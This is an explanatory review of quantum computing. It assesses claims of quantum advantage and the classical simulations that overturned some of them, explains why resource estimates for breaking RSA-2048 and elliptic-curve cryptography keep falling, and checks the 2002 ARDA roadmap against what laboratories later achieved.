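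An announcement of quantum advantage can involve three separate claims: that classical computers cannot do the task, that someone can check the answer, and that the answer is useful. The first two are hard to combine, because if no classical computer can calculate an answer, none can check it by repeating the calculation. Factoring avoids this problem, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but using Shor's algorithm to factor numbers that classical computers cannot would require a far larger quantum computer than anyone has.

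### Random circuit sampling

Researchers settled on a task called random circuit sampling. The experimenter picks a sequence of gates at random, runs it on n qubits and measures them all, which gives a string of n zeros and ones. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, in no simple pattern, and the task is to produce many strings with those probabilities. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, calls the task nearly useless, but it suits small, noisy quantum computers and is very hard for classical ones.

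An ordinary computer calculates the linear cross-entropy score by finding the ideal probability of each string the machine produced, averaging these probabilities, multiplying by the number of possible strings (2ⁿ for n qubits) and subtracting 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give its four strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A machine that outputs pure noise picks each string equally often, so the average is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine picks the likely strings more often, so the average is 0.365 and the score is 0.46. In large random circuits, the probabilities spread out in a predictable way, and a perfect machine scores about 1. A machine that gets the whole circuit right 10% of the time and otherwise outputs noise scores about 0.1.

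For the hardest circuits, no computer can calculate the ideal probabilities. Experimenters therefore score smaller circuits, or full-sized ones with a simpler structure, and extrapolate to the hardest ones. Hangleiter calls this a "proxy of a proxy" for the fidelity of the quantum state, though he thinks the evidence is as good as that in most physics experiments.

### Google's 10,000 years

In 2019 Google ran random circuits on 53 qubits of its Sycamore chip. According to the review *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), the hardest circuit had 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 one-qubit gates. Each two-qubit gate failed about 0.6% of the time, so all 430 would work in only about 7.5% of runs. Measurement errors of 4% per qubit reduce that to under 1%, and errors in the one-qubit gates bring the predicted fidelity down to 0.2%, which means only about one output string in 500 carried any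 signal.

Google Research's *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* reports that a quantum chip took 200 seconds to produce a million strings, and estimates that the fastest supercomputer would need 10,000 years to produce a similar output. But *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 10,000 years was the running time of one classical algorithm, and a better algorithm could be faster.

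The same month, IBM researchers proposed a classical simulation in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019). They planned to keep all 2⁵³ amplitudes, about nine quadrillion numbers, on the disks of the Summit supercomputer and load them into memory a slice at a time. They estimated that this would take two and a half days, about a thousand times longer than Google's chip took, but they never ran it. The simulation would have calculated every amplitude with high fidelity, while Google's samples were almost all noise.

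Later simulators used tensor networks, which represent each gate as a small table of numbers linked to the tables of neighbouring gates. The computer merges the tables in an order that keeps the intermediate ones as small as possible. The simulators also took advantage of Google's noise. To match a fidelity of 0.2%, a classical computer has to get only one string in 500 right and can choose the rest at random. Qiu and colleagues recount how the running time fell from days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) to hours and then minutes. Eventually a Chinese team with 1,432 GPUs produced better samples than Google's, about seven times faster. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), a critical review, says that classical algorithms had become ten orders of magnitude faster than those Google assumed. A speed-up of that size would reduce 10,000 years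 to about half a minute.

Larger experiments followed. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes a 56-qubit run at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) that took 1.2 hours. The same task was estimated to take eight years on the best supercomputer, though a later estimate was a few days on thousands of GPUs. Google then used 70 qubits, USTC 83 and Quantinuum 98. As far as Hangleiter knows, Google's first experiment is the only one in this series that anyone has matched classically. By September 2026 such a test no longer needed a specially tuned laboratory machine. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026), Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues produced a million strings from 61 qubits in 19 seconds on a machine that IBM offers over the internet. They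 estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a century, even though the fidelity was again only 0.2%.

### IBM's "utility" experiment, 2023

In June 2023 IBM tried a problem closer to physics. Kim and colleagues used all 127 qubits of a chip to simulate a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours and receive regular kicks from outside. They wanted average values, such as the overall magnetization, instead of random strings. To remove the effect of noise, they ran each circuit several times with the noise deliberately increased and extrapolated the results to zero noise. According to Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Quantum simulation (Supremacy)*, each data point took four to eight hours, though faster classical processing could have cut the total to about five minutes.

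IBM claimed evidence of "utility" rather than quantum supremacy. Utility meant accurate results at a scale where brute-force classical calculation fails. Within weeks, several groups had computed the same quantities with cleverer classical methods, in one case on a laptop. The chip's layout helped them. Each qubit has at most three neighbours, and the smallest closed loop contains twelve qubits, so the connections around any qubit look like a branching tree. A tensor-network method called belief propagation, which is exact on trees, works very well on such a grid.

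### Quantum Echoes, 2025

Google's next major claim also involved an average value. In the Quantum Echoes experiment on Willow, the machine ran a random circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured a different qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would exactly undo the forward run, so any change in the measured qubit means the disturbance had spread to it. The average value measured this way is called an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC. In the hardest version, the second-order OTOC, the machine runs the whole forward and backward sequence twice, and interference between different histories affects the result.

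Google measured the second-order OTOC on 65 qubits and estimated that a supercomputer would take more than 13,000 times as long to reach the same accuracy. In April 2026, a Google-affiliated paper, *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, reported that the method that had worked well on IBM's grid could not feasibly simulate this experiment.

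An average value, such as an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC), is easier to check than a set of random strings. Two perfect quantum computers sampling from the same 65-qubit circuit will almost never produce the same string, but they should measure the same OTOC, so researchers can use a second quantum computer to check the first one's result.

Classical algorithms have since made some progress on the problem. Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with circuit size when the qubits are in a line. Chaos in the circuit helps by suppressing all but the leading terms of the calculation. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026), two of whose authors were student researchers at Google at the time, does the same for the simpler,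 first-order OTOC. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, and Liu and colleagues say extending their method to that case is an open problem.

### IBM and Chicago, 2026

IBM (2026) announced on July 30 that it and the University of Chicago had performed a verifiable computation beyond the reach of classical computers. IBM's research director said "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which has three steps.

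1. Run a random circuit made only of Clifford gates, with extra qubits that check for errors, and discard every run in which a check fails. An ordinary computer can simulate this circuit and list properties that the final state should have. The team measured 80 of these, chosen at random, and found a fidelity of 0.38.
2. Add T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where they don't affect the checks. On IBM's hardware a T gate is just a change in the phase that the control software gives to later pulses, so it adds no noise, and the checks reject the same errors as before.
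3. Estimate how much fidelity the T gates could cost. The only danger is that an error that was harmless in the Clifford circuit does damage in the new one. The team's simulations put the possible loss at about 0.01. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the fidelity is at least 0.349.

These fidelities come from the second version of the experiment, because Manabe, Gu and Pan soon simulated the first version (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026).

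The first version had 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates. Manabe and colleagues simulated it by working along the line from one end to the other, instead of following all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes through time. With 70 layers of gates, this needs a table of only 2³⁵ numbers, however many T gates the circuit contains. They used 256 GPUs for 37.3 minutes, or about 159 GPU-hours, to calculate the probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published. The strings scored about 0.35, which agrees with IBM's certificate of at least 0.284. The simulation confirmed that the machine had worked as IBM said, but it also showed that classical computers could do the task.

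Martiel and colleagues, joined by Manabe, Gu and Pan, then closed the line into a ring, which defeats this shortcut. The new circuit had 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates. About 3.6 million runs produced 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes.

The paper describes error detection, although IBM's press release credits "a new error correction method" and some news reports repeated this. The team kept only about one run in 2,600. Even a run so noisy that all twelve checks gave random answers would pass once in 4,096 times, which helps explain why the fidelity of the accepted runs was no higher. In *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, Rojas (2026) wrote on December 3 of 70 error-corrected logical qubits. He also contrasted the result with earlier claims that had failed when sceptics found a classical shortcut, although Manabe and colleagues had found one for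 the 70-qubit circuit months before.

### How the checks helped the simulators

The advantage claimed for the ring lasted until November, when Qiu and colleagues produced 1,389 samples of their own with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908. This took 864 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 870 seconds on IBM's machine. For each sample, they chose the first 44 bits uniformly at random, calculated the amplitudes of all the million or so possible completions, and picked one according to the resulting probabilities.

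They found that the checks had made the circuit easier to simulate. T gates can go only in places the checks don't cover, and the checks cover nearly everything except the end of the circuit. As a result, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50. Most of the circuit was almost purely Clifford, and T gates near the end add little to the computation needed to simulate it.

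Qiu and colleagues also sampled an earlier 70-qubit IBM circuit that had no T gates and got its difficulty from an unusual final measurement. IBM's team had estimated that a classical simulation could take up to 10²⁵ seconds, millions of times the age of the universe, but this one took 21 minutes. The qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin flips, which left only the other 35 to calculate.

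Within a week of the classical result for the ring, IBM's team posted a third circuit with more T gates near the start:

| | First circuit | Second circuit | Third circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 70, in a line | 64, in a ring | 64 |
| T gates | 468 | 314, almost all late | 35 in the first half alone |
| Certified fidelity | at least 0.284 | at least 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Classical result | Probabilities of all published strings in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs | New samples in 14 minutes on eight GPUs | Beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues |

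The third circuit has seven checks instead of twelve, and its fidelity is less than half that of the second. This suggests a trade-off between checking a circuit and making it hard for a classical computer, but Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples to any general law of that kind, so a future design might manage both.

### Beyond reach, verifiable, useful

The evidence that quantum computers have done things classical computers cannot is strong, though many specialists remain unconvinced. When Hangleiter informally polled people in the field, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many remembered the simulation of Google's 2019 experiment and had not followed the larger experiments. He thinks they are wrong. He compares the evidence to that from 1980s tests of quantum theory, which used pairs of photons like those in Feynman's example and were convincing but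 left some loopholes open.

Some newer claims rest on weaker evidence. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two physics simulations by partner companies, on 74 and 56 qubits, in which the leading classical methods disagreed with each other and with the quantum computer. This shows those methods are unreliable for these problems, but another classical method might still work.

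Verification has advanced, but it still depends on trusting the machine. IBM's certificate assumes that T gates add no noise and that errors take a certain general form. A checker who doesn't trust the operator could hide a secret in the circuit that only a real quantum computer's output would reflect. The designers of an early scheme like this offered $25 to anyone who could beat it with a classical computer. In *Forging quantum data* (2023), Kahanamoku-Meyer beat it with an algorithm that extracts the secret, even from circuits with hundreds of qubits.

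Nobody has yet shown that a computation beyond the reach of classical computers is useful for anything except demonstrating that advantage. The closest to an application may be certified randomness, which uses random circuits to generate bits that a customer can trust to be unpredictable. A team demonstrated this on a trapped-ion machine in 2025, but needed classical supercomputers to verify the output. Quantum Echoes has a clearer link to science. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that related measurements in nuclear magnetic resonance can carry information about molecular structure. But Google's 65-qubit result came from random circuits and does not describe a molecule.

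### Why a better algorithm can reverse the result

Experimenters' estimates that a task would take a supercomputer a century assume the best classical method they know. The theorems behind random circuit sampling rest on unproved conjectures and concern what happens as circuits grow without limit, so they don't rule out a faster classical method for a particular circuit of 53 or 64 qubits. The experimenters also have to publish the circuit, so anyone can look for weaknesses in it.

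Adding qubits makes a circuit harder to simulate classically, and a 98-qubit circuit has about 35 trillion times as many amplitudes as Google's first. But the circuit's structure also matters. Classical computers have reproduced the results of IBM's 70-qubit circuits but, so far, not those of Google's 65-qubit echo experiment. Experimenters can't simply add gates to make simulation harder, because on a machine without error correction every extra gate lowers the fidelity.

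A new classical algorithm could overturn a claim of quantum advantage by showing that the task was easier than it seemed, but it would not affect error-correction milestones such as Willow's logical qubit outlasting its physical qubits.

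## How large a machine would break RSA-2048, and why does the estimate keep falling?

In 2012, a leading estimate was that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take a billion physical qubits. By 2025, the estimate for the same type of hardware was under a million, and in 2026 designs for other hardware lowered it to about 100,000 and then 23,000. The estimates fell because of better calculations and new assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Today's processors have a few hundred qubits at most.

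### How to build an estimate

The quickest way to estimate the machine's size is to multiply the number of logical qubits by the number of physical qubits each one needs. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives an example in which factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 4,096 logical qubits. Each needs 729 physical qubits to stay reliable through the 3.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so the machine needs about 3 million physical qubits in total.

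Craig Gidney of Google gives a much more detailed estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). He assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours. He also assumes that gates fail 0.1% of the time, a round of error correction takes a microsecond, and the control system needs 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. The estimate then takes five steps.

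1. Count the logical qubits and the expensive gates. The circuit needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, which is how a quantum circuit carries a digit in addition. It is not a Clifford gate, so it uses up magic states. The 6.5 billion gates are spread over about nine separate runs, or roughly 700 million per run.
2. Decide how rare logical errors must be. A run lasts about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds of correction, and involves up to 1,600 logical qubits including workspace. That gives about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per qubit per round, 93% of runs finish without one.
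3. Choose the code distance. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a surface code needs distance 25 to reach 10⁻¹⁵. Gidney allows 1,352 physical qubits for each patch.
4. Add up the physical qubits. Most of the logical qubits sit idle most of the time, so Gidney stores them in "yoked" surface codes. These are smaller patches with extra parity checks across a whole group of patches, and they need only 430 physical qubits per logical qubit.
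5. Work out the run time. Six magic-state factories together supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. The largest additions use 32 of these gates, and Gidney allows 2 milliseconds for each addition, including clean-up. Summing all the operations gives 12 hours per run, and about five days in total after allowing for failed runs.

The physical qubits from step 4 divide up as follows:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits each | Total |
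|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Qubits in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Magic-state factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds this up to a million qubits and a week, to leave room for inefficiencies.

### From a billion qubits to a million

The billion-qubit estimate comes from *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) compares that figure with its own estimate. All rows below assume a flat grid of qubits, a gate error of 0.1% and one microsecond per round of error correction. The last column multiplies qubits by days because a designer can often reduce one by increasing the other.

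| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Toffoli gates | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 340 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, fast version | 20 million | 7.4 hours | 2.7 billion | 5.9 million |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, one magic-state factory | 16 million | 6 days | 2.7 billion | 90 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 6.5 billion | 4.5 million |

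Better arithmetic accounts for most of the fall between 2012 and 2019. Gidney and Ekerå calculated that the 2012 circuit would still take 850 million qubit-days with the surface-code methods of 2019, so better codes alone would have cut the total by less than a quarter. The 2019 circuit has less than a hundredth as many Toffoli gates, partly because it replaces several multiplications with one by reading several qubits at once and looking up a precomputed product in a table. It also uses a variant of Shor's algorithm by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad that needs fewer multiplications.

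The 2025 estimate is a real improvement on the 2019 one, cutting the requirement for a run of about six days from 16 million qubits to 0.9 million. Compared with the fast 2019 version, it uses 22 times fewer qubits but takes 16 times longer, so the total in qubit-days hardly changes. The longer run time explains little of the drop in qubits, though, because slowing the 2019 machine to six days saved only a fifth of them.

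Better arithmetic and better error-correcting codes both helped lower the estimate. The 2019 circuit used about 6,200 logical qubits, and researchers had generally assumed that factoring an n-bit number needed at least n, to hold the remainder during the calculation. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer, with an old method called residue arithmetic. It represents a large number by its remainders after division by several small primes. To multiply 17 by 4 using the primes 3, 5 and 7, write 17 as (2, 2, 3) and 4 as (1, 4, 4). Multiplying each pair and reducing it gives (2, 3, 5), and the only number below 105 with those remainders is 68.

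Gidney's version uses roughly 20,000 primes of about 21 bits each. The machine handles them one at a time, so it needs only a small register for the current prime. It adds each result to a running total that keeps just the leading 33 bits. This makes the answer approximate, but the period can still be recovered from it. The original method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced this more than a hundredfold.

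Improved codes and magic-state factories account for the rest of the reduction. Without yoked storage, the 2025 machine would need about 2.1 million qubits instead of 0.9 million. Its factories are also smaller because they use cultivation, a way of preparing magic states that takes fewer resources. Six factories with as many patches as the 2019 ones would take up more than 970,000 qubits by themselves.

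Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to reduce the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Since then, improvements to the arithmetic have mostly reduced the number of gates. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search guided by a large language model to redesign the circuit. Gidney's circuit does a separate table lookup for each prime, while theirs shares each lookup among as many as 24 primes. One of their circuits needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, which is less than a sixth of the gates in Gidney's circuit but a thousand more logical qubits. Their smallest circuit has 1,306 logical qubits, only 17 fewer than the smallest they could make with Gidney's method.

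### Elliptic curves need a faster or smaller machine

Many systems, including secure websites, messaging apps and Bitcoin, now use elliptic-curve cryptography instead of RSA. Breaking it means computing a discrete logarithm, which Shor's algorithm can also do. The best known attack by ordinary computers is slower on elliptic curves than on RSA, so a 256-bit key is considered safe. But the shorter key is easier for a quantum computer to break.

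Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that hardware like Google's could break an elliptic-curve key with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. One of their circuits uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. They need about as many logical qubits as breaking RSA-2048 but about 70 times fewer gates, so a run takes roughly 20 minutes instead of days. Half the work doesn't depend on the key, so an attacker could do it in advance and then break a key in 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it goes through.

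The team kept its circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Here, a program tested the main part of the secret circuit on 9,000 random inputs, which depended on a fingerprint of the circuit itself so that the team could not choose easy ones. But by June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had published circuits with 1,192 and 1,446 qubits and similar gate counts. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later count, from the company Initio Intelligence, of 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits.

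### High-rate codes

A patch of surface code holds one logical qubit, however large the patch is, while high-rate codes store many in one block. Most high-rate codes are quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, in which every check involves only a few qubits, though these can be far apart. The largest code in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, or fewer than four data qubits per logical qubit, with a distance of up to 24. A surface code of distance 24 would use 576 data qubits per logical qubit.

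Such codes need long-range connections, which neutral atoms can provide. The stored logical qubits all share the same physical qubits, so it is difficult to operate on one without involving the rest. The neutral-atom design, from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, therefore moves logical qubits into a smaller block, operates on them there and moves them back.

The smaller versions of this machine do one Toffoli gate at a time and take a millisecond per round of error correction. With 11,961 atoms, such a machine would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 264 days. At the paper's gate speed, a machine with 13,255 atoms would take roughly 27 years to break RSA-2048. The paper also sketches faster versions that perform many gates in parallel. These would break the elliptic-curve key in 10 days with 26,000 atoms and RSA-2048 in 97 days with 102,000, but they rely on codes that the team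 had not yet published and on parallel operations that nobody has tested at that scale. The one-millisecond round is also an assumption, and recent experiments took several milliseconds.

The error rates of the largest codes are also extrapolated. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, failures were too rare for the team to simulate enough of them, so it simulated noisier hardware and extended the curve. *High-rate qLDPC processors* (2026), also from Caltech and Oratomic, partly addresses this with a new family of codes. The researchers simulated 15 billion operations on a block that stores 108 logical qubits in 540 data qubits, and saw two logical failures. That is much stronger evidence than an extended curve, although it is still a simulation with a simple noise model.

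High-rate codes could also shrink superconducting machines. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 qubits and about a month, at the error rate and speed Gidney assumed. But the wiring is much harder because, as Babbush and colleagues point out, each qubit must connect to ten others in a layout that does not fit on a flat chip. They add that the codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders. They consider a flat chip with half a million qubits the better understood and probably more feasible way to break elliptic curves. Both Google, which builds flat chips, and the start-ups promoting the alternatives have an interest in this comparison.

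### Cat qubits and the price of speed

Another way to save qubits is to assume hardware that makes fewer kinds of errors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the French company Alice & Bob. A cat qubit stores its state in a microwave field that oscillates in one of two opposite phases. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons, so the error-correcting code can be designed mainly to correct phase flips.

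The design factors RSA-2048 with 22,593 cat qubits in a little over three days. It assumes a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips came about once an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits. *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) combines several types of hardware and makes a similarly risky assumption, that one of them, a memory, has an idling error of one in ten billion.

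The table compares estimates for RSA-2048:

| Design | Physical qubits | Run time | Physical error rate | Round of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, flat grid | 0.9 million | 5 days | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues, fast hardware | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues, slow hardware | 9.5 million | a month | 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
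| Caltech and Oratomic, parallel | 102,000 | 97 days | just under 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| Caltech and Oratomic, one gate at a time | 13,255 | about 27 years | just under 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond |

A qubit count therefore means little without a run time. Slow hardware can compensate by doing more work in parallel, but that takes more qubits, as the two rows for Webster and colleagues show. Some of the extra qubits are needed to make magic states. Babbush and colleagues calculated that breaking an elliptic-curve key in nine minutes takes about 25,000 physical qubits for making magic states if each round lasts one microsecond, and 2.5 million if each lasts 100 microseconds. Fast hardware can also use more qubits to finish sooner. Alice & Bob's design would factor RSA-2048 in an hour and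 a quarter if it had 611,000 cat qubits instead of 23,000.

### How firm are the numbers?

Most of these estimates assume a physical error rate of 0.1%. At the error rates of Google's Willow chip, a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would require a distance-81 surface code, or about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, nearly ten times Gidney's figure. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) re-estimated the resources needed to break RSA-2048 using the range of error rates measured on superconducting hardware. The 90% interval spans a factor of about forty, and its midpoint is several times the conventional figure.

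Some qubits on a real chip will also be defective, like the poorly performing measurement qubits that limited the distance-5 code on IBM's chip. Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

David Shaw, chief analyst at the consultancy GQI, warned in April 2026 that some of the savings from different papers are mutually exclusive, so they can't all be multiplied together. For example, Gidney's circuit for addition relies on operations that need few resources in the surface code but many on cat qubits, so Pappalardo and colleagues had to redesign it.

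### Fifteen, twenty-one and a dog

While the estimates fell, the numbers that laboratories factored with Shor's algorithm hardly grew. IBM's liquid NMR machine factored 15 in 2001, and a team at the University of Bristol factored 21 with photons in 2012. No later experiment appears to have run the algorithm on a larger number without using prior knowledge of its factors.

Even the Bristol experiment was designed with some advance knowledge of the answer. It used the powers of 4, which leave the remainders 4, 16 and 1 on division by 21 and then repeat. The apparatus had room for only these three remainders, and the number of remainders is the period.

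Factoring a number becomes trivial if you already know a base with period 2. For 21, one such base is 8. Since 8² = 64 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 21, the period is 2, and 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 + 1 = 9 share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. Every product of two different odd primes has a base like this, but finding it is as hard as factoring the number. In 2013 John Smolin and colleagues at IBM showed that someone who has such a base can "factor" a number of any size with two qubits. They concluded that the difficulty of an experiment depends on the length of the period it finds, not on the size of the number.

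Other records replaced Shor's algorithm with a search for the lowest value of an expression that an ordinary computer had already simplified. In 2014 Nike Dattani and Nathaniel Bryans pointed out that a four-qubit experiment that had factored 143 had, in effect, also factored 56,153, which the experimenters had not noticed. This works because the factors of 56,153, 233 and 241, differ in only two binary digits, which leaves almost nothing for the quantum computer to find.

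Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus parodied such results in 2025 in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. The home computer was a VIC-20 from the early 1980s, and the dog, Scribble, factored both 15 and 21 by barking three times. They also sensibly recommend that experimenters use random factors they don't know in advance and not simplify the problem on an ordinary computer first. Gutmann also takes the lack of honest records as a sign that the threat to cryptography is overblown. This argument is weaker because it treats the size of the number factored as a measure of hardware progress.

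### Why the size of the number is a poor measure

In a 2025 blog post, Gidney explained why 21 is so much harder to factor than 15. Shor's algorithm multiplies by x, x², x⁴ and so on, modulo the number being factored, and each multiplication depends on one qubit of the first register. For 15 with x = 7, the multipliers are 7, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so six of the eight multiplications do nothing. Multiplying by 4 is also easy, because modulo 15 it only rearranges the four binary digits. For 21 with x = 2, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and they never reach 1. By Gidney's count, an efficient circuit for factoring 15 has 21 two-qubit gates, while one for factoring 21 has 2,405, about 115 times as many.

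If each gate fails 0.1% of the time, the circuit for factoring 15 runs without a fault 98% of the time, but the circuit for factoring 21 does so only 9% of the time. Without error correction, the circuit for a somewhat larger number would almost never work. Physicists could spend years making their gates a few times more reliable and barely increase the largest number factored.

With error correction, the record could rise suddenly. An error rate of 0.1% implies a surface code suppression factor of roughly 10. At that factor, a logical error rate of 10⁻⁴, about what an encoded version of the circuit for 21 needs, requires a code distance of 5 and 49 physical qubits per logical qubit. The 10⁻¹⁵ that Gidney requires for RSA-2048 needs a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. Using about 30 times as many physical qubits per logical qubit therefore makes logical errors a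 hundred billion times rarer. The larger machine also needs far more logical qubits, but once the code works well, the remaining problem is mostly size.

A quantum factoring record would also give little warning. Ordinary computers factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), so a quantum computer would have to factor a number of about a thousand bits to beat them. Gidney estimates that a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, which is half the logical qubits and a sixth of the gates that RSA-2048 needs.

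Pappalardo and colleagues propose an easier test, computing a discrete logarithm for a 512-bit prime, which ordinary computers can also do. The test still uses every part of the full algorithm, while they say factoring a 128-bit number would not. It needs only 208 logical qubits, and they estimate that about 6,700 cat qubits could run it in 21 minutes.

Logical error rates can show progress even sooner. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) converts Gidney's estimate into a target for the whole machine, including a T-gate error rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. On Helios, even storing a logical qubit in the distance-7 code for one round has an error rate nearly 30,000 times higher.

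## What did forecasts and roadmaps predict, and how have they fared?

Official targets for quantum computers date back to 2002, so some are now old enough to check. Laboratories reached most of the early research goals many years late. Companies have met many of their own targets, though some companies changed the target first. The highest-stakes forecasts are for a machine that can break RSA-2048, and their dates are still in the future.

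### The American roadmap of 2002

The first official American schedule came from the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an agency that paid for research on behalf of US intelligence. A panel of experts, among them DiVincenzo, Wineland and Vazirani, began work on it in January 2002 and published a first version that December. The revised version, ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), gives the goals in full. By 2007, the panel wanted laboratories to do three things:

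- encode a single qubit into a logical qubit made of several physical qubits
- correct the errors of that logical qubit repeatedly
- transfer its state to another set of physical qubits with high fidelity

The goal for 2012 was to implement a concatenated code, which nests one error-correcting code inside another. The panel expected the first stage to take about ten physical qubits and the second about 50, roughly what two levels of Steane's code would need. A machine of that size was supposed to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits and approach the limit of what ordinary computers can simulate.

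The panel called its overall objective "a desired outcome, not a prediction". But the panel also thought it "realistic to predict" small-scale fault tolerance within a decade, so it seems fair to compare the goals with what happened.

| Goal | Target | When laboratories got there |
|---|---|---|
| Encode one logical qubit | 2007 | 1998, in liquid NMR, against phase flips only |
| Correct its errors repeatedly | 2007 | 2011 against phase flips only, 2021 against both kinds of flip |
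| Transfer its state to other qubits | 2007 | 2021 between error-detecting codes, 2024 between error-correcting ones |
| About 50 physical qubits, near the limit of simulation | 2012 | 2019 |
| A concatenated code of about that size | 2012 | By 2026, on Helios, with some runs discarded |

The first goal for 2007 was partly achieved before the panel met. The other two were achieved 14 and 17 years late, if the code has to handle both bit flips and phase flips, as a useful code must. The last row of the table is based on the version of the iceberg code that places one iceberg code inside another to hold 48 logical qubits in 80 ions. Shor's nine-qubit code, which laboratories had prepared by 2021, is technically a concatenated code too, but the panel clearly had a larger machine in mind.

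Gate quality accounts for much of the delay. The last step the panel listed toward the 2007 goals was to perform gates precisely enough for fault tolerance, which superconducting gates achieved only in 2014. When the panel first met, most of the field was still working with single qubits. Even so, most people who commented on the first version found the goals "ambitious yet attainable", and in 2004 the panel considered setting an even faster schedule. It decided against this because the uncertainties were too great to commit to one approach.

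That caution about technologies has held up better than the dates. The panel refused to pick a winner and noted that the best technology might not have been invented yet. It also warned against judging an approach only by its results so far. Liquid NMR had completed many of the steps on the panel's list, but the panel rated its prospects for growth as poor, and the method later stalled.

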